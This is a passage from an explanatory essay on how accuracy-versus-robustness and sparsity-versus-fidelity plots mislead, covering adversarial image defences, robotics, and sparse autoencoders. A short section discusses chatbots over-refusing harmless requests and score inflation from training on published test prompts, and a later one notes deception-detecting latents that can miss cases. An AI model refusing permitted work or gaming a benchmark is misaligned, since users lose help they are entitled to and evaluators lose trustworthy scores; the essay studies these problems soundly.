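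A fixed test makes published figures much easier to compare. But designers can optimise for it, and a defence can pass despite a weakness that none of the four attacks exploits.

### The dummy-class defence

In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such a weakness in a recent family of defences. A normal CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs, one for each class, and picks the highest. A dummy-class defence has twenty, because it adds a dummy for each real class. During training, it learns to assign clean cat pictures to "cat" and attacked cat pictures to "dummy cat". In use, it counts either output as "cat".

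AutoAttack tries to push some other output above the one for the true class. With this defence, the easiest output to raise is usually the paired dummy. The attack achieves its aim, but the classifier still answers "cat". To cause a real mistake, an attack has to raise a third output above both "cat" and "dummy cat". Yu and colleagues' attack therefore pushes down both outputs at once and puts more weight on whichever is currently higher. They tried it on three versions of the defence, each built on a different form of adversarial training:

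| Training method with dummy classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Robust accuracy (new attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |

The new attack reversed the order of the three versions and their comparison with methods that have no dummy classes. It lowered the first row's robust accuracy to 29.52%, below the 46.74% that Wang and Liu report for plain PGD training. Before the new attack, the first row had appeared to dominate plain PGD training, which has 82.92% clean accuracy in their figures. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the three versions lost 10 to 15 points but kept their order.

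More computing power would not have fixed AutoAttack's result. AutoAttack used 4,900 steps per image, while a 100-step version of the new attack had already cut the first defence's accuracy under attack to 32.01%. AutoAttack's four attacks search in different ways, but they all optimised the wrong objective for this defence. The new figures are also upper limits on robustness, and a later attack could lower them.

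### When TRADES overstates its own robustness

TRADES has no dummy classes and no deliberate trick, but its training can produce gradient masking by accident. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs came out like this:

| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
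|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

On a plot that uses PGD, the unstable run dominates the regular one, but under AutoAttack it has about half the robust accuracy. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers the unstable network's accuracy far more than PGD does, which indicates gradient masking.

The likely cause is the second term of the TRADES loss. It shrinks if the network's outputs stay the same when the image changes, but it also shrinks if the search inside the training loop fails to find changes that would alter them. The search can fail because the network has developed a jagged error surface on which gradient-based searches get stuck. In some unstable runs, the network classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones, which should not happen if the attack is working.

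How often this happens depends on the training settings. Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of settings and counted those that were at least 8 points more accurate under PGD than under Square Attack. With a weight of 1, all ten had a gap this large at every batch size and learning rate tested. With a weight of 3, the count ranged from none to all ten, and with a weight of 6 it was never more than one. Varying this same weight traces the TRADES curve, so using PGD alone would inflate the low-weight end most and distort the curve's shape as well as its height. The problem was less common on datasets with fewer classes, so these counts may overstate it for CIFAR-10.

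AutoAttack exposes this fault because one of its four attacks doesn't need gradients. Many developers use PGD to choose between training runs because it saves time, but they may then pick the unstable run.

### How much of the improvement was early stopping?

Like attack strength, how well the baseline was trained can distort the plot's comparison between methods. TRADES appeared to be a large advance in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 comparison, with a robust accuracy of 56.61% against 47.04% for PGD adversarial training.

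Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that TRADES's lead over PGD training came mainly from when training ended. When they trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy on test images rose to 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end. Ordinary image classifiers rarely get worse with longer training, so researchers were used to training for as long as possible. The published TRADES result came from an earlier checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

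They then applied early stopping to PGD training too. With the network architecture and 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, the best PGD checkpoint reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above TRADES, so early stopping was enough to close the apparent gap. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent algorithmic improvements on PGD training.

The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the test images, which can favour a lucky result. To check this, they held back 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1%, against 53.3% when they used the test set, so the bias was small. They also tried two kinds of weight penalty and two kinds of data augmentation, and none worked better than stopping early. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra unlabelled images worked better, reaching 59.8%.

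The comparison concerned only robust accuracy, and TRADES can still be useful because its weight lets a developer choose a point on the curve. But a new method's lead over a baseline means little unless its developers chose when to stop training both in the same way, preferably using held-out images and a strong attack.

### Certified bounds and their cost

The main remedy for unreliable attacks is to prove that no attack can succeed. A certificate for an image is a proof that every allowed change leaves the classifier's answer the same. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so

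certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

One way to get certificates is to make the network a 1-Lipschitz function, meaning that its outputs never change by more than its input does. If the correct class's score is more than 2ε above every other score, a change of size ε can't close the gap, because it lowers the correct score by at most ε and raises any other by at most ε. Checking this takes one run of the classifier per image. The guarantee covers every change of size ε or less, so neither gradient masking nor a poorly chosen attack can inflate the certified robustness.

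Rice and colleagues describe certification methods that compute exact answers using logic solvers or integer programming, but these don't always scale to large networks. Faster methods use approximations and may fail to certify images that are in fact safe. Training a network so that its certificates are easier to find can also greatly reduce its accuracy. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues list a clean accuracy of only 27.07% for a 2018 network by Wong and colleagues, who developed one of the early certified methods. The PGD-trained network in the same table had 87.30% clean accuracy, and its 47.04% accuracy under a PGD attack was still well above the other network's clean accuracy. That result is old, and certified training has developed since.

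Loose certificates also limit what a comparison can prove. If classifier A has a certified accuracy of 40% and classifier B has 30%, B may still be more robust, because its certificates may miss more of the images that are safe. Certificates don't cover changes outside the budget, such as a rotation or a sticker.

### Where CIFAR-10 stands now

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared RobustBench's models with ordinary classifiers. The leaderboard had 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget, all published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Both figures are far above those for TRADES in 2019, which is further evidence that the early curves were not a limit set by the data. But the best model still fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack, and it classifies roughly three-quarters of those correctly when they are unaltered.

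The best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.50%, so the most robust model is 5.9 points lower. Bunzel points out that papers on robust training rarely report this comparison. They usually plot robust models against one another, which doesn't show how much accuracy a user would lose by switching from an ordinary classifier. Part of the gap comes from differences in network design. Across the leaderboard, the average loss was 12.0 points against the best ordinary classifier, but 7.6 points when Bunzel matched robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture.

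## Has a better accuracy-versus-robustness curve meant a safer system?

Even an exact measurement of a classifier's robust accuracy, which no stronger attack could lower, would cover only one kind of change to one set of images and count every mistake equally. Once the classifier is deployed, attackers can make other kinds of change. Most users won't attack it, but their photographs will differ from the test images, and some mistakes will do far more harm than others.

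### Attacks outside the training budget

An L∞ budget, such as 8/255, caps the change to each colour value separately. An L2 budget caps the overall size of the change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, asked how well training against one kind of attack protects against others. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their six "unforeseen" attacks include warping the image, tampering with its JPEG compression and adding fog or snow. An optimiser chooses the details of each attack to cause the most mistakes. To put the attacks on one scale, they divided a network's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack, times 100. A score of 100 means the network did as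 well as the best result from training against the attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Average unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against larger L∞ changes improved both scores up to a budget of 4. Raising the budget from 4 to 16 added 17 points to the L∞ score but took almost 5 off the unforeseen score. The L∞ score therefore worked as a proxy only at small budgets, which is the pattern extremal Goodhart requires.

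A plot of clean accuracy against the L∞ score can also rank two methods wrongly. The L∞ network with a budget of 8 scores three points higher than the L2 network with a budget of 2,400 on both measures, but 8.5 points lower against unforeseen attacks. Even so, choosing the L∞ network would have given about three-quarters of the L2 network's improvement over ordinary training.

A much larger comparison shows that the answer depends on the attack. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models. Standard robust accuracy predicted robustness to attacks with a larger budget or a different norm well, with an R² above 0.7 in every setting. It also predicted robustness to an attack that changes an image's colours. But for CIFAR-10 models trained with an L∞ budget, it explained almost none of the variation in robustness to an attack that warps the image, or to one that limits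 how different the image looks.

On Li and colleagues' leaderboard of CIFAR-10 models, one method ranked 70th on standard robust accuracy, so a developer choosing from the top ten would not have considered it. It ranked third when they also counted new attacks and new images. Its standard score was 53.8%, compared with 70.7% for the leader, but it averaged 46.2% against unforeseen attacks, compared with the leader's 35.8%.

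Attackers can also choose whichever attack works best. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. This is less alarming if the strongest attacks in the set are unrealistic. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that even the standard budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because simple detectors spot the altered images almost every time. A classifier with a detector might therefore be safer than its robust accuracy suggests, though an attacker could try to fool the detector too.

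### New images without an attacker

Classifiers usually lose accuracy on photographs from a new source, even if nobody has tampered with them. A robust model might lose less, but a simple comparison can mislead because models start from different accuracies. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new images, but it has lost much more. They therefore define

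effective robustness = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on original images),

where β(x) is the accuracy on the new images that one would expect from an ordinary model with accuracy x on the original ones.

They estimated β from 78 ordinary models and then measured effective robustness in a collection of 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. On ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the original test set with new images, β fitted the ordinary models almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). Among the other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. Resistance to attacks therefore helped predict accuracy on these images hardly any better than clean accuracy alone did. A method that gives up clean accuracy for robustness will usually do worse on ImageNetV2.

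A model with positive effective robustness may still not be worth using. Taori and colleagues also tested models on sets of nearly identical video frames, counting a set as correct only if the model got its hardest frame right. On one collection, adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points higher on average than their accuracy on single frames predicted. But the adversarially trained models with one common architecture scored 8.5 points lower on average than the same network without a robustness method, because their accuracy on single frames was so much lower.

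In one of the exceptions, an adversarially trained model did 22.7 points better than expected and 5.7 points better than its undefended counterpart on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

Li and colleagues tested whether robust accuracy on the original images predicts robust accuracy on new images under the same attack. It did, with an R² above 0.9, for most of the 23 image changes they tested, such as blur or a new source of photographs. Fog, contrast changes and noise were among the exceptions. One method lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9.

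Clean accuracy likewise predicted clean accuracy on the new images. But on CIFAR-10, neither clean accuracy nor robustness on the original images clearly correlated with the other measure on the new ones. The plot is therefore useful for many kinds of new images if a developer knows which measure matters for the deployment. Clean accuracy matters more if few users will attack the system.

Leads on the robustness axis also tend to shrink when the test images change. In a selection of 20 CIFAR-10 models that Li and colleagues published, the most robust model led the least robust by 27 points on the original images and 19 on the changed ones. ImageNet models with ten more points of standard robust accuracy had only about one more point of robust accuracy on images with fog.

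*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) compares ways of adversarially training large pretrained models and tests their robust accuracy on shifted images. Its proposed method had the highest robust accuracy under every shift tested, though the attack was PGD with only 20 steps. If the concern is difficult natural conditions, training for them directly may work better. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes using generative models to imitate natural changes during training, which gave up to 20 to 30 points more accuracy in such conditions than leading adversarially robust classifiers.

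### Robots that have to complete a task

A classifier in a robot affects what the robot does next, and a few mistakes at critical points can make a task fail. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network detects hand gestures that switch the robot on or off. Another uses laser scanner data to select one of seven movements.

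They trained the gesture network with L∞ budgets of 0, 1 and 2, then ran the robot through seven scenarios. They trained the second network to satisfy increasingly strict versions of a rule against driving forward into a nearby object, using a certified method so that its safety guarantee did not depend on the strength of an attack.

| Network and training | Clean validation accuracy | Result in seven scenarios |
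|---|---|---|
| Gestures, ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, budget 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, budget 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Movement, ordinary | 84.7% | 7 completed |
| Movement, safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 completed |
| Movement, safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 completed |
| Movement, safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 completed |

An eight-point drop in the movement network's accuracy made the robot fail two of its seven scenarios. The failures at levels 1 and 2 happened only while it was driving forward, close to the situations that the safety rule covers, whereas the gesture network's extra mistakes were spread across the scenarios. An average over test inputs doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in particular situations.

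However, Lechner and colleagues found a scanner input that made the ordinary movement network choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The certified networks were immune to such inputs, but nobody attacked the robot during the seven scenarios, so the test measured the drawbacks of this protection without its benefit.

A year later, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues checked whether newer methods had changed the result. They trained 456 models for three tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

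In the driving task, a network steered a simulated car through 400 runs for each design and training budget. Heavy adversarial training hurt the larger network and the vision transformer least, but no model drove safely at the larger budgets, whereas most ordinarily trained models completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data. Earlier work on image classification found that smoother activation functions increased robustness at about the same clean accuracy, giving a better tradeoff curve, but networks that used a smoother function drove worse in the simulator.

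For the movement task, larger networks gained only a few points, and none with a safety guarantee reached the 80% accuracy that the physical robot had seemed to need. Results on the gesture task were more encouraging. Its test accuracy comes from 459 new images meant to resemble real use, and its robust accuracy comes from the validation set under an attack with a budget of 8.

| Gesture network | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
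|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, budget 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| Small vision transformer, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer, budget 8 with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness. That depends on how often someone attacks. If a share q of images are attacks, the expected accuracy is roughly

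(1 − q) × test accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

For the ResNet50, adversarial training with a budget of 2 improves overall accuracy only if at least about a quarter of images are attacks. If we compare the best transformer in the table with the best ordinary one, the break-even point is about 5.5%. The true figure could be higher, because the robust accuracies were measured with a single gradient attack and are therefore upper bounds. Test accuracies also varied by several points between training runs.

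This formula treats all errors alike. But an attack that makes a robot hit someone is much worse than a missed gesture, so protection would be justified even if attacks were rarer. For a robot that nobody attacks, the ordinary network is still the better choice.

The clean accuracy lost in exchange for robustness also varies between tasks. In Bunzel's comparison of matched architectures, the average loss was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, so a tradeoff that looks acceptable on the easier dataset may lose too much accuracy on a harder one.

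Recent robotics papers report better results, mostly measured as task success under attack. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) concerns robots that handle objects using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. An attack on two cameras reduced success to 22.2% on one set of tasks and 10.0% on another. Adding a defence learned on a third set raised these figures to 87.2% and 68.6%, without adversarial training on the first two sets. Averaging several learned defences worked less well than that one alone, but a more careful way of merging them reached 95.4% and 79.4%. These gains show how much a defence can help under attack, which the seven scenarios in 2021 could not show.

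A training loss can track this kind of success. In *RobustVLA* (2025), the success rate under disturbances to the robot's actions rose from 44.5% to 53.3% as the worst-case training loss fell from 0.0686 to 0.0240. The loss measures how far the robot's movements differ from human demonstrations, so it is closer to the task than an image classifier's accuracy.

### Robust networks as a starting point for new tasks

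The plot can also make a method look worse than it is. Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with less data. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually adapt better, so a developer who isn't concerned about attacks would normally reject a robust network for its lower accuracy.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, adapted robust and ordinary networks to 12 image classification tasks and found that the robust ones usually did better. When they trained only a linear classifier on each network's features, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 tasks, though the lead was tiny on three. On CIFAR-100, the robust networks averaged 81.2% and the ordinary ones 60.1%. When they retrained the whole network, the robust networks led on nine tasks, tied on one and trailed by less than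 0.2 points on two. The best robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects in photographs.

Robust networks had an extra setting to tune, the training budget, which could have given them an unfair advantage. Salman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the budget with one set of random seeds and reporting results from another. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other tasks, so no single robust network was best for every task.

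Among networks with the same level of robustness, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on other tasks well. Across six architectures trained with a budget of 3, it explained 97% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adaptation. It was not a reliable predictor when robustness also varied. One robust network with 66.1% accuracy on ImageNet reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary network with a different architecture had 77.3% on ImageNet and reached 97.5%. Salman and colleagues leave the reason open, but one possibility is that adversarial training makes a network ignore details that people also ignore, so the features it learns are more useful on other tasks.

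Higher accuracy on a new task doesn't show that the adapted network still resists attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares networks trained in several ways and finds that vulnerability on ImageNet strongly predicts vulnerability on new tasks when only a linear classifier is added. For one network, MoCoV3, adding the same disturbance pattern to every image reduced performance by 36% on ImageNet and 43% on the new tasks. The ranking of networks by vulnerability on ImageNet is therefore a useful guide for this form of adaptation, even if the size of the damage changes.

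### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Chatbot developers face a similar tradeoff. They can plot the share of harmful requests a model refuses against the share of harmless requests it answers. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the first axis and zero on the second. To make the second axis informative, test writers often choose harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process, because few chatbots would refuse a request for something like a pasta recipe.

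Testing only harmless requests that sound dangerous can reverse a comparison. Suppose chatbot A wrongly refuses 20% of these requests and B refuses 10%, so B looks better on the plot. On ordinary requests, which the test leaves out, A refuses 0.1% and B refuses 0.5%. If 1% of a million harmless requests sound dangerous, A refuses 2,000 of those and 990 ordinary ones, for a total of 2,990. B refuses 1,000 and 4,950, for a total of 5,950. B therefore refuses almost twice as many harmless requests in use, even though the test scores were correct.

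The other axis, refusal of harmful requests, has a problem closer to that of robust accuracy. People who want harmful help can reword their requests, and tests that adapt to a particular model generally produce lower refusal scores than a fixed set of prompts. The drop can differ between models, so it can change their ranking. Developers may also train on published prompts or close copies of them, which can raise a model's score without making it better at recognising harm.

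The image results suggest that a ranking is more likely to hold for new prompts of the same kind than for new kinds of request. Robust accuracy carried over well to most new sources of images and to larger perturbations, but hardly at all to some attacks of a different type. A chatbot's refusals might carry over to fresh questions about the same topics in the same style, but not to another language or a long conversation. This is only an analogy, because small changes to pixels have no exact equivalent in text, and a single word can change the meaning of a request.

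Refusal is also a crude measure of safety. A test that counts only refusals and answers has no category for clarifying questions, such as asking for the missing dose in Plaut's medical task. An agent could refuse the most obviously dangerous requests and still cause harm while carrying out an ordinary one.

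## What does a sparsity-versus-fidelity curve measure, and can the wrong dictionary win it?

Sparsity and fidelity are much easier to measure than robust accuracy, since anyone with an SAE and enough text can measure both precisely. But researchers want a dictionary whose latents match the concepts inside the language model, and neither sparsity nor fidelity measures that match. Researchers can measure it by generating artificial activations from concepts they chose themselves. In several such experiments, the dictionary with the better sparsity-versus-fidelity curve matched the chosen concepts less well.

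### Three measures of fidelity

Let x be the activations at one token and x̂ the SAE's reconstruction of them. The simplest measure of fidelity is

mean squared error = average of ‖x − x̂‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two, averaged over many tokens. Its size depends on how large the model's activations are, so most papers rescale it:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

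where x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 400 from x̄ and the SAE's error is 100, its explained variance is 75%.

The third measure, loss recovered, concerns the language model's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the model's usual loss in predicting the next token, H* is its loss when the experimenter replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when the experimenter replaces them with zeros. Suppose these are 2, 2.2 and 12 nats. Loss recovered is then 98%, which sounds nearly perfect. But a rise of 0.2 nats means that the probability the model gives to the correct token has fallen by about 18% on geometric average. The score is high mostly because the zeros do so much damage.

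All three measures are averages, so they give little weight to rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one token in 100,000, and an SAE that ignores it makes an extra squared error of 100 each time. In the example above, ignoring the concept would lower explained variance by only 0.00025 percentage points. The concept could still be the one that matters most, for example if it were a plan to deceive the user.

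### A perfect score for a useless dictionary

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1. No other SAE could beat it on the plot, but it would be a lookup table, with a separate latent for every possible pattern of activations. A sentence about French poetry and one about French cooking would activate two unrelated latents, and nobody could tell from the dictionary that both involve France.

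The other end of the curve has an equally trivial solution. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 numbers in its activations at each layer. A dictionary with two latents for each number, one for positive values and one for negative, would also reconstruct the activations perfectly, but with an L0 of up to 2,304. The plot correctly penalises this dictionary for not being sparse, but it doesn't penalise the lookup table.

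Comparing SAEs with equal numbers of latents rules out a complete lookup table. But a dictionary of limited size can still score better on this curve if its latents represent common combinations of concepts instead of the concepts themselves.

### Fifty known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with artificial data. They created 50 "features", which are directions in a 100-dimensional space, all at right angles to each other. Each artificial activation is the sum of the features present in it, 11 on average, and some features tend to appear together or apart. The features stand for a language model's concepts, so an ideal SAE would have one latent for each feature.

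They trained SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11, which matches the data, learned all 50 features exactly. The SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, but its others were mixtures of features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst.

They then built a second SAE by hand from the true features and also limited it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 new samples, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the hand-built one had 4.88. The trained SAE's error was 44% lower even though none of its latents were correct and all of the hand-built SAE's were.

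This happens because an SAE with an L0 of 5 has to leave out about six of the features present in a typical sample. A pure latent contributes only its own feature, while a mixed latent also contributes a little of the features that usually accompany it, which are likely to be among those the SAE left out.

A smaller experiment with five features shows the pattern more clearly. On average, two features were present at a time, and the first tended to appear with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution, but training it with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, the component was negative. The researchers suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a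 meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

### What the two theorems prove

Their first theorem covers two features at right angles and an SAE that can use only one latent at a time. If the features sometimes occur together, the dictionary with the lowest error mixes them. In their example, the first feature occurs alone in 40% of samples, both occur in 40%, and neither occurs in the rest. The mixed latent points in the direction 0.6 × first feature + 0.4 × second feature.

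| Features present | Share of samples | Error, pure latent | Error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong when the first feature occurs alone, but it avoids missing the second feature completely when both occur.

The second theorem extends this to any number of features and any limit K on the number of active latents. Suppose that in some samples latent i is active and feature j is present, but there is no room for latent j. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε then changes the average error by about

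−2ε × (share of such samples) × (average of mᵢmⱼ in them),

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. The harm in all other samples is only proportional to ε². With strengths of 1 and a tilt of 0.1, the error falls by 0.20 in a sample where feature j would have been left out, and rises by 0.01 in one where feature j is absent. A small enough tilt always helps, however rare the first kind of sample is. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the error, and training that starts there will leave it. The theorem's condition holds whenever some samples contain more than K features.

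Both theorems omit the constant offset that real SAEs add to every reconstruction. That probably explains why the theorems require only that features occur together, whereas the five-feature SAE stopped mixing when the features were uncorrelated. An offset can supply the average amount of whatever the SAE leaves out, so mixing helps only if one feature's presence changes how likely another is.

### The plot would reject a perfect SAE

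Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also plotted sparsity against fidelity for the 50-feature data. At every L0 below 11, the trained SAEs had less error than the hand-built one. In this range, a comparison on a language model would favour a method that scrambled the model's true concepts over a hypothetical one that always found them.

The dominance proof assumes that a method's value depends only on the two plotted quantities. That assumption fails here because either correct latents or well-chosen mixtures can produce a low error. Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity-versus-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. Even "necessary" seems too strong at low L0, where the hand-built SAE shows that a perfect dictionary can have a bad curve.

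Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, so the test is useful even though, on the artificial data, it is unfair to the hand-built SAE, which nobody should run at an L0 of 5 when 11 features are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right L0 from how similar the latents' directions are, because latents that share mixed-in features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. For the language models they tried, their estimate was roughly 200, while most published SAEs have an L0 below 100. They warn that the method is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one.

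Starting training with too low an L0 can also do lasting harm. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11. When L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. A developer who is unsure of the right L0 should therefore start high.

### Feature absorption

Mixing lowers the error when L0 is too low. A related fault, feature absorption, lowers L0 and can leave the error unchanged. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains it with the word "short". An SAE with one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" needs both to represent the word. If the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, the general latent can stay inactive on that word, and the SAE reconstructs it equally well with one fewer active latent.

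The two-feature example above has the same structure, because the second feature never occurs without the first. A dictionary with one latent for the first feature alone and another for both together would have no error, even with one active latent per sample. It would beat both the pure and the mixed latent on the plot. But no latent would represent the second feature by itself, and the latent for the first feature would miss half of that feature's occurrences.

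Chanin and colleagues produced absorption with four artificial features. The first was present in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE learned them perfectly. When the second could occur only with the first, the first latent stopped firing on samples that contained both, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features. The average number of active latents fell from 0.40 to 0.35 with no loss of fidelity, so the faulty SAE dominates the correct one.

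They found the same thing in a Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to "starts with S" as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. To check that the model used this information, they measured how much latent 1085 helped the model name the word's first letter. The effect was large, but it disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent.

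People usually interpret a latent by reading the examples on which it fires most strongly. For latent 6510 these would all start with S, so a reader would not learn from them that "short" is missing. A latent for deceptive behaviour could have similar gaps, and someone using it to detect deception might learn of them only after it missed a case.

Absorption is a problem for people who want to read a latent as a detector of one concept, which is how most researchers hope to use SAEs in safety work. Someone who wants to compress activations can accept it, because they have no reason to use two latents where one will do.

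### SynthSAEBench

Toy models with four or 50 features might exaggerate these problems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are present at once, and some are far more common than others. About two-thirds belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can occur only if a more general one such as "dog" is present. Because there are far more features than dimensions, the features' directions overlap slightly, as researchers believe they do in language models.

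Each SAE had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have too few. Besides explained variance, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used two measures of how well an SAE recovers the true features:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages the similarity of their directions.
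- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

They compared five SAE designs at L0 values between 15 and 45, training each SAE from five random starts. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1 scores, so a developer who chose by the curve would have picked one of the worst dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs had poor explained variance but the best MCC and F1, except at the lowest L0, where many of their latents almost never fired. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs scored close to each other on all three measures.

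A Matching Pursuit SAE differs from the other designs by selecting latents one at a time, whereas an ordinary SAE computes them all in one step. Matching Pursuit picks the latent that best fits the activations, subtracts that latent's contribution, picks the one that best fits what remains, and so on. This reduces error more effectively, but what remains after a few steps includes accidental overlaps between features as well as features not yet found.

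To test whether Matching Pursuit exploits these overlaps, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. With more overlap, the other designs explained less variance, as expected for a harder problem. Matching Pursuit explained more variance, but its MCC and F1 scores fell, so its improvement in fidelity cannot have come from finding more of the true features.

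Even the best Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Linear probes, which learn from labelled examples of each feature, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Those 4,096 features may not be quite the same as the ones the SAEs' latents resembled, but the probes' success shows that a simple detector could extract the information from the activations.

### Korznikov and colleagues' experiment

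Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also found low recovery in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but with a different winner. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. Unlike the features in SynthSAEBench, these occur independently of one another. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a failure could not be due to too few latents or too low an L0.

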